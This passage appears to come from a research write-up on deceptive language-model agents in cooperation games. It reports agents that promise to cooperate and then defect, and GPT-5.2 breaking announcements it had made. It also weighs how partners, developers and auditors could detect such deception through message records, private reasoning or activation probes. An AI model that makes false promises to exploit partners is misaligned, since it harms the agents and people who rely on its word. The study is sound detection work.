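Tirapongprasert and colleagues also attribute the deceiver's success to blame being anonymous in a group. But the prompt listed every agent's past moves under that agent's label, so the others could see who had promised to clean and then harvested. They had no way to punish or exclude the deceiver. The players in Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy experiments could punish individual contract-breakers, and an institution like the one Flores and Han modelled could do the same for a group.

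The public goods experiment compared fixed groups and did not model how a population would evolve, so it shows that a lone deceiver can profit from honest agents but not that deceivers would take over. Messages did protect benevolent groups from a lone neutral agent, which earned 4.03 among three benevolent agents without messages but only 1.50 with them.

### Who can see which evidence

A partner normally sees only an agent's messages and moves, but these can be enough to identify a deceiver within a few rounds. At an execution error of 10 per cent, a neutral agent defects after promising to cooperate about 11 per cent of the time, and a deceptive agent about 77 per cent. If a partner initially considers the two types equally likely, one broken promise raises the probability that the agent is deceptive to about 88 per cent, and a second raises it to 98. This assumes that these are the only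 two types and that the partner knows their rates, which it may have to learn again in a new game or with an updated model.

The company that runs an agent can also see its prompts, private reasoning and declared moves. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' set-up, the agent chooses its move before writing its message, so the company could compare the two without using a probe and stop a false promise before it was sent. Outsiders often see less because some developers, including OpenAI, filter the reasoning they release.

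Reading activations requires access to the model while it runs. A developer has this access and can grant it to an auditor, but a partner using a rival's closed model would have to rely on the auditor's report. The report would be most useful before a single important encounter, when the partner has no record of kept and broken promises. Even a perfect reading of the agent's intention could not reveal a decision the agent had not yet made. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke 29 per cent of its announcements, and in nearly all of these cases its private plan had not indicated the move it went on to make.
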